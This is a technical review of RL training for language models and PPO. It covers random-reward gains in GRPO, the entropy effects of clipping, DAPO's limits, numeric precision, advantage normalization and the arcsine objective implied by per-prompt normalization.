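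GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when rewards are assigned by coin flip, it penalizes correct answers as often as it reinforces them. The fact that most of the rewarded answers are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with how the model behaved before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and about 61% of those answers were right, compared with 35% of the others. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

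So a process that strengthens whatever a model already tends to do could help this model and not others. This doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen existing tendencies.

### Why equal limits favor common tokens

Shao and colleagues answer that PPO's limits on a token's new probability are proportional to its old probability. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 has a cap of 1.02, which no probability can reach. A token that starts at 0.02 has a cap of 0.024. Clipping can therefore stop the rare token from gaining more probability, but it can't stop the common one.

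With random rewards, the sign of the advantage does not depend on the token, and positive and negative advantages cancel on average while the ratio is within the clipping limits. Outside the limits, clipping keeps only the samples that push the ratio back toward them, as with other noisy advantages.

The example of the two caps is incomplete because the probabilities in a state must sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and the rare token's limits are 0.12 and 0.18. If noise raises the rare token's probability above 0.18, clipping pushes it back down, which lowers entropy. If noise reduces it below 0.12, clipping pushes it back up, which raises entropy. The common token can't reach its cap, but clipping at the rare token's lower limit still counteracts the policy becoming too certain.

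The two effects don't cancel. Let $q$ be the rare token's current probability. With ordinary gradient steps, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is 0.148 at the upper limit and 0.106 at the lower one. The upper limit is also closer in log-odds, since moving from 0.15 to 0.18 changes them by 0.22, while moving to 0.12 changes them by 0.26. Noise will therefore tend to carry the probability to the upper limit sooner, and clipping will push it back harder there. Over many batches, this should shift probability toward the common token.

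### Whether clipping caused the gains

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by disabling clipping in three ways. They removed it from the loss, or changed either of two batch sizes so that the actor took only one step on each batch, which keeps every ratio at 1. In their main comparison, only the clipped run showed a robust gain and produced more code. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

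Further runs weakened this result. Training became very erratic when clipping was removed from the loss, but some random seeds still reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batch sizes were stable and did not improve, but they had only an eighth as many updates. Shao and colleagues therefore presented clipping as a hypothesis in the 2025 version of the paper and left the exact mechanism for future work. They give the clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

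In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same model and closely matched settings. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Across several runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit, and concluded that clipping was too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

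The runs are better evidence than the calculation. The factor of 17 compares the typical sizes of the two terms, but under random rewards the unclipped term averages zero, so its total over $n$ updates grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. A consistent bias grows as $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller could match the unclipped term's total after about $17^2$, or 290, updates, although clipping is unlikely to push in exactly the same direction every time. The calculation is also rough because it uses the learning rate of the network's weights as the step size in a simplified update of the token probabilities.

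Both groups saw gains without clipping, so the gains don't require it. Clipping could still make them more likely or more stable, as Shao and colleagues' results suggest.

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. Ordinary Llama models get worse with random rewards, but they found gains in a Llama model that had been distilled (trained on a stronger model's answers). Without clipping, the distilled model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. A smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not gain in the same way, and the 7B model made little progress when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

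Their theory measures how much of the learning signal for correct answers random rewards destroy. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The variance falls in the same proportion, which helps explain why stronger models have smoother training curves. But the expected loss always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less left to learn, so the theory doesn't explain why random rewards would improve it.

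A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Chen and colleagues reply that their smaller Qwen model did not improve, although it may be contaminated too. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

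The improvement may also look larger than it is because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could substantially raise the model's initial accuracy.

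None of this affects Chen and colleagues' finding that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which is consistent with the token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues also explain the rise, using a state with two tokens. They show that unclipped random updates raise entropy on average when the likelier token has a probability above 0.824, and lower it when the two probabilities are closer. A nearly deterministic policy can't become much more deterministic, so random updates mostly make it less so.

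### Clip-low and clip-high have opposite effects

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends mainly on the token's probability and the sign of its advantage. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the pattern below in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* and confirm it by restricting clipping to tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3.

| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
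|---|---|---|
| Common | Lowers entropy | Raises entropy |
| Rare | Raises entropy | Lowers entropy |

When one token dominates a state, clipping mostly affects the rare tokens. If a token has probability 0.95, its probability ratio can't exceed about 1.05, and the ratio falls to 0.8 only if the other tokens' total probability grows from 0.05 to 0.24. Clip-high therefore lowers entropy, because it mostly removes updates that would make rare tokens more likely, while clip-low raises entropy because it mostly removes updates that would make them rarer.

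Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula. It is simplest for the natural policy gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the action probabilities instead of the parameters. Let $S(a) = -\log\pi(a) - H$, which is positive for tokens that are more surprising than average. For a small step in one state,

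$$\Delta H \approx \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,S] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}\big]\Big).$$

The expectations are over the current policy's tokens, and $\eta$ combines the step size with how often the state occurs. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ is 1 for tokens whose ratio is below the lower limit and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}$ is 1 for tokens whose ratio is above the upper limit and 0 otherwise. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping, and it is zero for random rewards. The second term is the effect of clip-low, and the third is the effect of clip-high. If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

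Park and colleagues prove that entropy moves in these directions when one token has nearly all the probability. The minimum probability depends on vocabulary size and is roughly 0.987 for 150,000 tokens. The proof covers one step on one sample and applies when that sample is the dominant token. Many states meet the probability condition, but not all. In their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, some token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of states before training and in 86% after 360 steps.

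The effect depends on what the model has already learned. When Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform, entropy stayed about constant. In pretrained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, training with random rewards consistently reduced it. Entropy fell even in model families whose accuracy didn't improve, which suggests that lower entropy alone doesn't produce the accuracy gains.

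Their most direct test used correct rewards and AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient using running averages. They gave a 3B Qwen model one ordinary update, then made four identical copies of the model and optimizer state. Each copy got a second update on the same data in the same order, one with no clipping, one with only clip-low, one with only clip-high, and one with both. Clip-low alone raised entropy by 0.00054, and clip-high alone lowered it by 0.00157. With both, entropy was 0.00094 lower than without clipping.

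This experiment isolates clipping well because nothing else differed between the copies. But it measured the effect of only one update, and the effects over a full run depend on how the policy changes in response.

Park and colleagues also removed each limit for whole training runs on a 7B Qwen model. They measured pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts, and the average accuracy of those attempts. The table shows averages across four mathematics benchmarks over three runs, with standard deviations.

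| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No clip-low | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No clip-high | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Without clip-high, the upper clipping limit, the model solved more problems at least once, but a typical attempt was no more likely to be right. The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On MATH-500, pass@32 fell from 88.3 to 85.7 and results varied far more between runs, so removing the limit may reduce stability.

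### The reward's own effect on entropy

Correct rewards usually reduce entropy too, sometimes so fast that it falls nearly to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

An account that Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, which Chen and colleagues restate, ties the change in entropy to a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when the actions a model already favors tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only the first leads to a reward of 1. The advantages are $+0.1$ and $-0.9$, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is $+0.198$, and entropy falls. If only the second token leads to the reward, the covariance is $-0.198$ and entropy rises. Pretrained models are often right when they are confident, so the first case should be more common.

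This is the first term in Park and colleagues' formula, since $\mathbb{E}[A\,S]$ equals $-\text{Cov}(\log\pi, A)$. The covariance formula therefore describes the reward's effect, and the other two terms add the effect of clipping. With random rewards, the covariance is zero on average, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Chen and colleagues point out that this contradicts their observations, mainly because the covariance formula leaves out clipping.

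With correct rewards, clipping and learning from the reward both affect entropy. When Park and colleagues removed only clip-high, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under correct ones. Adjusting the clipping limits can slow the loss of entropy, but part of the loss comes from the policy learning which answers are good.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that a covariance formula predicted the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. Their general formula replaces the advantage with the change in each token's logit (the number the network assigns a token before converting these numbers to probabilities). Because that change could come from the reward, clipping or anything else in the update, a successful prediction confirms the approximation but supports the reward explanation less than the 95.5% figure suggests.

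### DAPO's higher upper limit

To try to prevent entropy collapse, DAPO, a GRPO variant from 2025, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. A token with probability 0.02 can then reach 0.0256, instead of 0.024, before clipping removes its positive samples. The change doesn't affect a token with probability 0.85, because its old cap was already above 1.

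Park and colleagues' results explain why this would help, since a looser upper limit weakens the part of clipping that lowers entropy. They also suggest tightening the lower limit, which raises entropy by making clip-low act more often. Across 15 combinations of the two limits on a 3B model, changing either one adjusted entropy gradually.

Chen, Shi and colleagues point out that raising the limit for every token also gives common tokens more room to rise, which makes the policy more certain. For example, a token with probability 0.7 could previously rise to 0.84 before clipping stopped it, and can now rise to 0.896. They propose an upper limit that is looser for rare tokens and tighter for common ones, and entropy rose steadily when they used it.

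In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) compared several algorithms on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model uses software tools to complete tasks. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy during training, while DAPO kept considerably more. RLOO, which they ran with one update per batch so that clipping had no effect, also lost less entropy than GRPO but still lost some. GRPO and RLOO differ in several ways, including how often they reuse data and how they scale advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from clipping.

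DAPO's fixed upper limit can also raise entropy too much. In some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs, entropy grew out of control. Their version adjusts the limit during training, raising it by 5% when entropy is below its initial level and lowering it by 5% when entropy is above, within a range of 0.2 to 0.32. It scored higher than ordinary DAPO and kept entropy steady.

### Rounding errors in the probability ratio

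Imprecise arithmetic may partly explain some reported collapses. Training software often stores a model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. It then calculates the probability ratio from the rounded log-probabilities.

A token with probability 0.02 has a log-probability of about $-3.91$. Near that value, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are $1/64$ apart, so rounding two log-probabilities can change the calculated ratio by up to 1.6%. The errors don't cancel, because exponentiating makes an upward error larger than a downward error of the same size. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit sooner and the lower one later, which is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment.

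They measured this shift directly and found that, with rounding, more tokens reached the upper limit and fewer reached the lower one. They then kept full precision for the ratio and trained in float16, a 16-bit format with more digits but a smaller range than bfloat16. With both changes, DAPO's entropy rose rapidly on AppWorld with an 8B Qwen model, where it had previously collapsed.

This shows that precision can determine whether entropy rises or falls, but not that rounding in the ratio was the main cause. The experiment made both changes together, and float16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. For the token in the example, rounding would bias the ratio upward by only about 0.002% on average, which seems too small to cause a collapse. Individual rounding errors or the switch to float16 may have mattered more. Petrenko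 and colleagues say only that some collapses in earlier work may have been artifacts of precision.

### Whether entropy predicts performance

Entropy alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, in which performance $R$ rises as entropy $H$ falls. Chen and colleagues, however, saw accuracy improve both when entropy rose and when it fell. In one case with harder training data, their policy became nearly deterministic without becoming more accurate.

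Yu, Li and Wu compared six training objectives on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500. For the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks and ended with some of the lowest entropy. For the larger model, KL-Cov had the highest average, while Clip-Cov's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps late in training. They ran each objective with only one seed per model, so the exact rankings are unreliable, but the results show no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy.

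Entropy seems more closely related to how much a model can still discover. Across the 15 combinations of limits that Park and colleagues tested, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with more entropy over the whole of training tended to reach higher test accuracy, especially on AppWorld, which requires more exploration than AIME. When they took models trained on one task and continued training them on the other, the GRPO models, whose entropy had collapsed, learned much less than the DAPO models.

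Average entropy combines different kinds of uncertainty. A model may become more certain because it has stopped making mistakes, or because it has abandoned alternative methods that also worked. Yu, Li and Wu measured entropy separately in correct and incorrect answers and found it was higher in the incorrect ones for all 12 trained models. Average entropy can therefore fall simply because the model gets more answers right.

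## What does normalizing advantages over a batch change?

Normalizing advantages over a batch changes the actor's learning signal but not the returns the critic learns to predict. Subtracting the mean leaves the actor's average update almost unchanged until clipping removes samples. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the relative strength of any entropy bonus depend on the spread of the advantages, and it amplifies noise when that spread is small. A large study of simulated robots found that normalization made little difference, but its agents had no entropy bonus, so it could not test this effect on the bonus.

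PPO code replaces each advantage in the actor's loss with

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. The critic's target still uses the original $\hat A_t$.

Suppose a batch has four advantages: 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 1.22, so normalization turns them into about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The second action did better than the critic predicted, but the update no longer reinforces it. The last two matched the critic's prediction, and the update now makes them less likely.

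### Subtracting the mean

These pushes look wrong one sample at a time, but on average they cancel, as they do for any baseline. Suppose we add a constant $b$ to every advantage. While clipping removes no samples, this adds to the policy term in each state

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,b = b,$$

which doesn't depend on the current policy and so has no gradient. When an unlucky neutral action loses probability in one sample, the other actions in that state lose it in theirs.

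The batch mean depends on every sample in the batch, so subtracting it multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/N$ when the $N$ samples are independent. This shrinks the expected update by 25% for four samples and about 0.1% for 1,024, without changing its direction.

The mean also reflects the critic's accuracy. Advantages average zero when the critic is accurate, so a mean of 1 suggests either luck or predictions that are too low. If the critic's predictions are 1 too low in every state, the true advantages in the example are 2, 0, −1 and −1, and subtracting the mean recovers them. If the critic is wrong in only some states, subtracting the mean shifts the error onto the others.

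Clipping breaks the cancellation because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. Suppose two equally good actions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the shift gives both an advantage of −1. Updates from other states have lowered the rare action's probability to 0.15, a ratio of 0.75. Clip-low now removes the rare action's samples from the gradient, and the common action's samples lower its probability until the rare action is back at 0.16, a ratio of 0.8. Without the shift, both advantages would be zero and these samples would not change either probability. With a shift of +1, clip-high would instead cause any ratio above 1.2 to be pushed back down. Subtracting the mean can therefore affect the policy's entropy even where no action is better than another.

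Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) object in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that subtracting the mean can hamper exploration by turning a small positive advantage negative. Without clipping, subtracting the mean has zero effect on average, so any such harm must come from clipping or from noise in finite batches.

Leaving out the mean can be far worse when no critic supplies a baseline. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains a language model to use tools, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With the batch mean subtracted, the model averaged 36.2% on three mathematics benchmarks and made 3.30 tool calls per attempt. Without the negative updates from failed attempts, it averaged 9.8% and stopped using tools. In expectation, and without clipping, both updates point in the same direction, though the one without failures is smaller. The collapse presumably came from factors this calculation leaves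 out, such as sampling noise and data from older policies. A PPO critic already provides a baseline, so subtracting the batch mean should matter much less in PPO.

### The drifting weight of the entropy bonus

Dividing by $\sigma$ would only change the scale if the policy term were alone in the actor's loss. With an entropy bonus of weight $c$, the actor maximizes, in simplified form,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A] + cH = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat A] + c\,\sigma H\Big).$$

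The temperature is therefore $c\sigma$ in units of reward. With $c = 0.01$, it is 0.05 when the spread $\sigma$ is 5 and 0.001 when the spread is 0.1. The balance between reward and entropy can thus change fiftyfold during training, even with fixed settings. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, a policy that settles at a temperature of 0.05 picks it 88% of the time, and a policy that settles at 0.001 picks it practically always.

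*SeeUPO* (2026) argues that whole-batch normalization preserves the best policy, because it subtracts the same mean from every advantage and divides by the same standard deviation $\sigma$. That argument is for an update with no entropy term. When the update includes an entropy bonus of fixed weight, dividing by $\sigma$ changes which policy is best.

The spread also depends on the policy, which can remove the balance point altogether. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by $g$, and picks the better one with probability $p$. With an exact critic and no noise in the rewards, the advantages are $(1-p)g$ and $-pg$, so $\sigma = g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a large batch, the expected update to the log-odds of the better action is

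$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} - c\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward gap $g$ cancels out. If $c$ is below about 1.5, the expression is positive at every $p$, so the policy keeps moving toward certainty. At $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, the push from the reward is more than 200 times the push from the bonus. Without normalization, the same bonus and a reward gap of 0.02 would hold the policy at $p = 0.88$.

Real returns are noisy, which keeps the spread from reaching zero. If noise adds a standard deviation of 1 to the returns in this example, the normalized policy also settles at about 88%. With a standard deviation of 5, it settles at about 60%. The final policy's randomness then depends on noise unrelated to which action is better, even if the critic predicts the average reward correctly.

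Letting $\sigma$ set the scale is useful because, as *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out, exploration depends on the ratio of the temperature to the reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, normalized advantages stay the same once the critic has adjusted, and so does the effect of a given $c$. Without normalization, the designer would also have to multiply $c$ by 100 to keep the same effect.

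### Batches with almost no signal

When a batch contains no useful information, normalization scales up the noise in the advantages. Suppose every action in a batch is equally good, but small errors in the critic give advantages of 0.01 and −0.01. Normalization turns these into 1 and −1. A batch with real advantages of 5 and −5 would give the same values, so the actor would take equally large steps in both cases.

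This is a particular problem when rewards are rare. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the amplified noise can outweigh the entropy bonus and stall exploration. They also object that normalizing advantages fixes the emphasis on return relative to entropy, whether or not any reward is within reach. This agrees with the drift described above, because the bonus has a fixed weight relative to a typical advantage, so its weight relative to the reward has to change.

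Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on experience the model generates. It divides the actor's advantages by

$$\max(1, S),$$

where $S$ is a moving average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Large returns shrink, while small ones stay as they are. In the example, errors of 0.01 would remain 0.01. The bonus weight is $3\times10^{-4}$ in every task, so the temperature in reward units can't fall below that number, though it still rises with $S$. The agent doesn't subtract a mean, because its actor's loss has no ratio clipping and an offset wouldn't change the expected gradient.

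Hafner and colleagues report finding no settings that were stable across all their tasks with the alternatives to return normalization, including normalized advantages. When they removed DreamerV3's stabilizing techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, return normalization was the second most important. This supports their method, but DreamerV3 differs from PPO in too many ways for the result to apply directly to PPO.

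### Minibatches and whole batches

PPO usually splits a batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each. The standard code computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for every minibatch, as the ICLR Blog Track post emphasizes. An action's normalized advantage therefore depends on which other samples are drawn into the same minibatch.

| Split of (3, 1, 0, 0) | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|
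| No split | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| (3, 1) and (0, 0) | 1, −1 and 0, 0 |
| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 1, −1 and 1, −1 |

The action with advantage 1 gets no push when advantages are normalized over the whole batch. In one split it gets a push down, and in the other it gets as large a push up as the best action. PPO reshuffles the samples on every pass, so the same action can get pushes in opposite directions within one round of training.

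Larger minibatches reduce this effect. The sampling error of the mean is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent samples, which is an eighth of the standard deviation for 64 samples, a common choice for simulated robots, and a sixteenth for the 256 in the standard Atari settings. At these sizes, only advantages close to the mean are likely to change sign. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the noisier statistics of small batches as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large ones.

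*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) tested two explanations for why normalization hurt agents navigating to a given point in a building: division by a tiny standard deviation $\sigma$ early in training, and poor minibatch statistics later on. The researchers set a minimum of 1 for $\sigma$ and replaced minibatch statistics with moving averages. This beat minibatch normalization with a simple network, but made no significant difference with a larger one. Training still became unstable later on, so these two effects don't fully explain the harm.

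### What reaches the critic

Reward scaling and value-target normalization sound similar to advantage normalization, but both affect the critic's training.

| Operation | Effect on the actor's signal | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalization | Shifts and rescales it | Return, in the original units |
| Reward scaling | Rescales it | Return, in scaled units |
| Value-target normalization | Only through the critic's predictions | Return, from standardized targets |
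| Symlog value targets | Only through the critic's predictions | A compressed average of return |

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting a mean. Subtracting a constant from every reward would change the incentive to end an episode, as a constant entropy reward does, but subtracting a constant from every advantage would not.

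If the code both scales rewards and normalizes advantages, a constant reward scale would cancel out of the actor's signal. It could still affect the actor through the critic, for example by changing how quickly the critic learns or how tightly a limit constrains its predictions. In fact the scale changes during training, so the critic also has to adjust to changing units.

Value-target normalization standardizes the returns the critic is trained to predict and converts its output back into returns. If past targets average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, a return of 500 becomes a target of 2, and an output of 2 becomes a prediction of 500. The critic still estimates the average return, so normalization mainly changes how easily it learns.

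Symlog, another DreamerV3 technique, does change what the critic estimates. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds it to PPO by fitting the critic to $\text{sign}(y)\ln(|y|+1)$ instead of the return $y$, then reversing the transformation on the critic's output. Suppose returns from a state are 0 half the time and 100 otherwise. A critic trained with squared error on the returns themselves would predict 50, the expected return. With the transformed targets, it would predict their average, 2.31, which converts back to about 9, so even a well-trained critic would fall far below the expected return.

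Despite this, symlog greatly improved PPO on Atari when the rewards kept their original sizes, which differ enormously between games. PPO with symlog did worse than ordinary PPO when the code replaced rewards with their signs, and on 35 control tasks with well-scaled rewards. Sullivan and colleagues also tried dividing advantages by a range of returns, as DreamerV3 does, without changing the critic's targets. They found that this had only small effects and worked best with ordinary advantage normalization, which would cancel the division if applied afterward.

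### Experiments on simulated robots

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested advantage normalization in a large study of PPO's design choices. For each of five simulated robots, they drew 2,000 random configurations and trained three agents with each. The configurations varied the learning rate, several clipping limits, and whether the code normalized observations, value targets or the advantages in each minibatch. The researchers measured average return over all of training and compared the 95th percentile of configurations with and without each feature.

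Advantage normalization made little difference, but value-target normalization had a large effect. It was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and clearly hurt performance on Walker2d. The researchers suspect that it changes how fast the critic learns.

The experiment's design explains part of the null result. The agents had no entropy bonus, so there was no bonus whose relative weight could drift as the advantages changed scale. They also used the Adam optimizer, which largely undoes any steady rescaling of the loss. The learning rate varied between configurations too, so a suitable step size could turn up both with and without normalization. Normalization could still have amplified noise in batches with little reward signal, but such batches were probably rare because these robots receive a reward at nearly every step.

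Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, got a different result on a similar set of robots. Every form of advantage normalization they tried improved performance when they tuned the entropy weight, two learning rates and the GAE parameter $\lambda$ separately for each robot. They tested 625 combinations of these settings in more than 4.3 million PPO runs, with entropy weights from 0.001 to 10 and no reward scaling.

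They also tested the claim that normalization makes settings such as the entropy weight easier to choose. They measured sensitivity as the average score with settings tuned for each robot, minus the average score with the best single combination for all five. Every form of advantage normalization increased sensitivity, which counts against the claim, though the measure covers all four settings and doesn't isolate the entropy weight.

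Normalization can raise sensitivity without being a bad default. With minibatch normalization, the tuned score rose more than sensitivity did, so the score of the best single combination must also have risen. That score fell for the two versions based on percentiles, because sensitivity rose more than the tuned score did.

Adkins and colleagues used an entropy bonus in every run and, apart from normalization, did not control the size of the rewards. Either difference could explain why normalization mattered more in their experiments than in those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but neither group tested this.

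### Results for language models

Most recent comparisons on language models use no critic, so the baseline has to be the batch mean or the mean for each prompt. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, compares minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization. The choice did not significantly affect test performance or how much longer the answers grew.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over the whole batch. With 1,024 or more samples, both are nearly constant and add little bias, while the standard deviation of a few answers to one prompt is noisy and can be close to zero. In a test of general conversation, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. On mathematics with a Python tool, a version that first subtracts each prompt's mean and then normalizes over the batch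 averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. That version also changed the KL penalty, so the gain may not come from normalization. The paper cites a larger study, ScaleRL, which found batch-level normalization only "slightly superior".

Batch statistics can drift over a run even if they are nearly constant within each batch. With rewards of 0 and 1 and only the batch mean as a baseline, the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.1 when 99% are. Because normalization divides the advantages by this standard deviation, an entropy bonus of fixed weight counts for a fifth as much relative to the reward at 99% correct as at 50%.

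Based on tests with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, also recommend subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On easy problems, where nearly all rewards are the same, they found that training was more stable and effective without the division.

Using the batch mean alone can fail when prompts differ widely in difficulty. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that whole-batch normalization gave almost no benefit in training a model to rewrite search queries and documents, because the advantages mostly reflected each query's difficulty. Subtracting the mean within each group worked best. A query's difficulty cancels in expectation, like any other constant, but it adds a lot of noise when there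 are few samples.

Qi and colleagues ran the most direct test that uses a critic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so a good method should approach a perfect score. Training reward was similar with and without batch normalization, but accuracy on the separate AIME 2025 problems was higher without it. With normalization, the largest advantages kept growing as the model improved.

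Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 1 everywhere and a fraction $f$ of answers fail. Successes then have an advantage of 0 and failures have an advantage of −1. Normalization changes the −1 to $-\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is about −10 when 1% of answers fail and −32 when 0.1% do. Without normalization, the total push from failures shrinks in proportion to $f$ as they become rarer. With normalization, it shrinks only roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$, so a few unlucky answers can keep changing a policy that has almost nothing left to learn.

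Qi and colleagues then added normalization back to a successful run on about 40,000 problems. The advantages grew less than in the small test, and leaving normalization out gave only a modest improvement. They expect normalization to do the most harm when a model is near its best performance, and they suggest that this model was still some way from that point. They recommend unnormalized advantages as the default.

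## What objective results from normalizing rewards within each prompt?

With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group of answers per prompt, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt trains the actor to maximize the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Compared with maximizing average success, this gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The extra weight is much smaller with groups of eight answers, a common choice.

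GRPO has no critic and uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, which estimates $p$. A value head trained well on the same rewards of 1 and 0 would also predict $p$ at the end of the prompt.

### From success probability to arcsine

Let $R$ be the reward for an answer $y$. The gradient of the success probability is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - p)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, GRPO's expected update is therefore

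$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as Davis and Recht showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). The derivation assumes fresh data, on which clipping has no effect, and no KL penalty.

GRPO weights a small gain in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, about 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. Normalizing over a whole batch divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't create these differences between prompts.

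### A trade between two prompts

Suppose an update makes the model worse at one prompt and better at another.

| | $p$ before | $p$ after | Change in $p$ | Change in $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.100 |
| Prompt B | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.148 |
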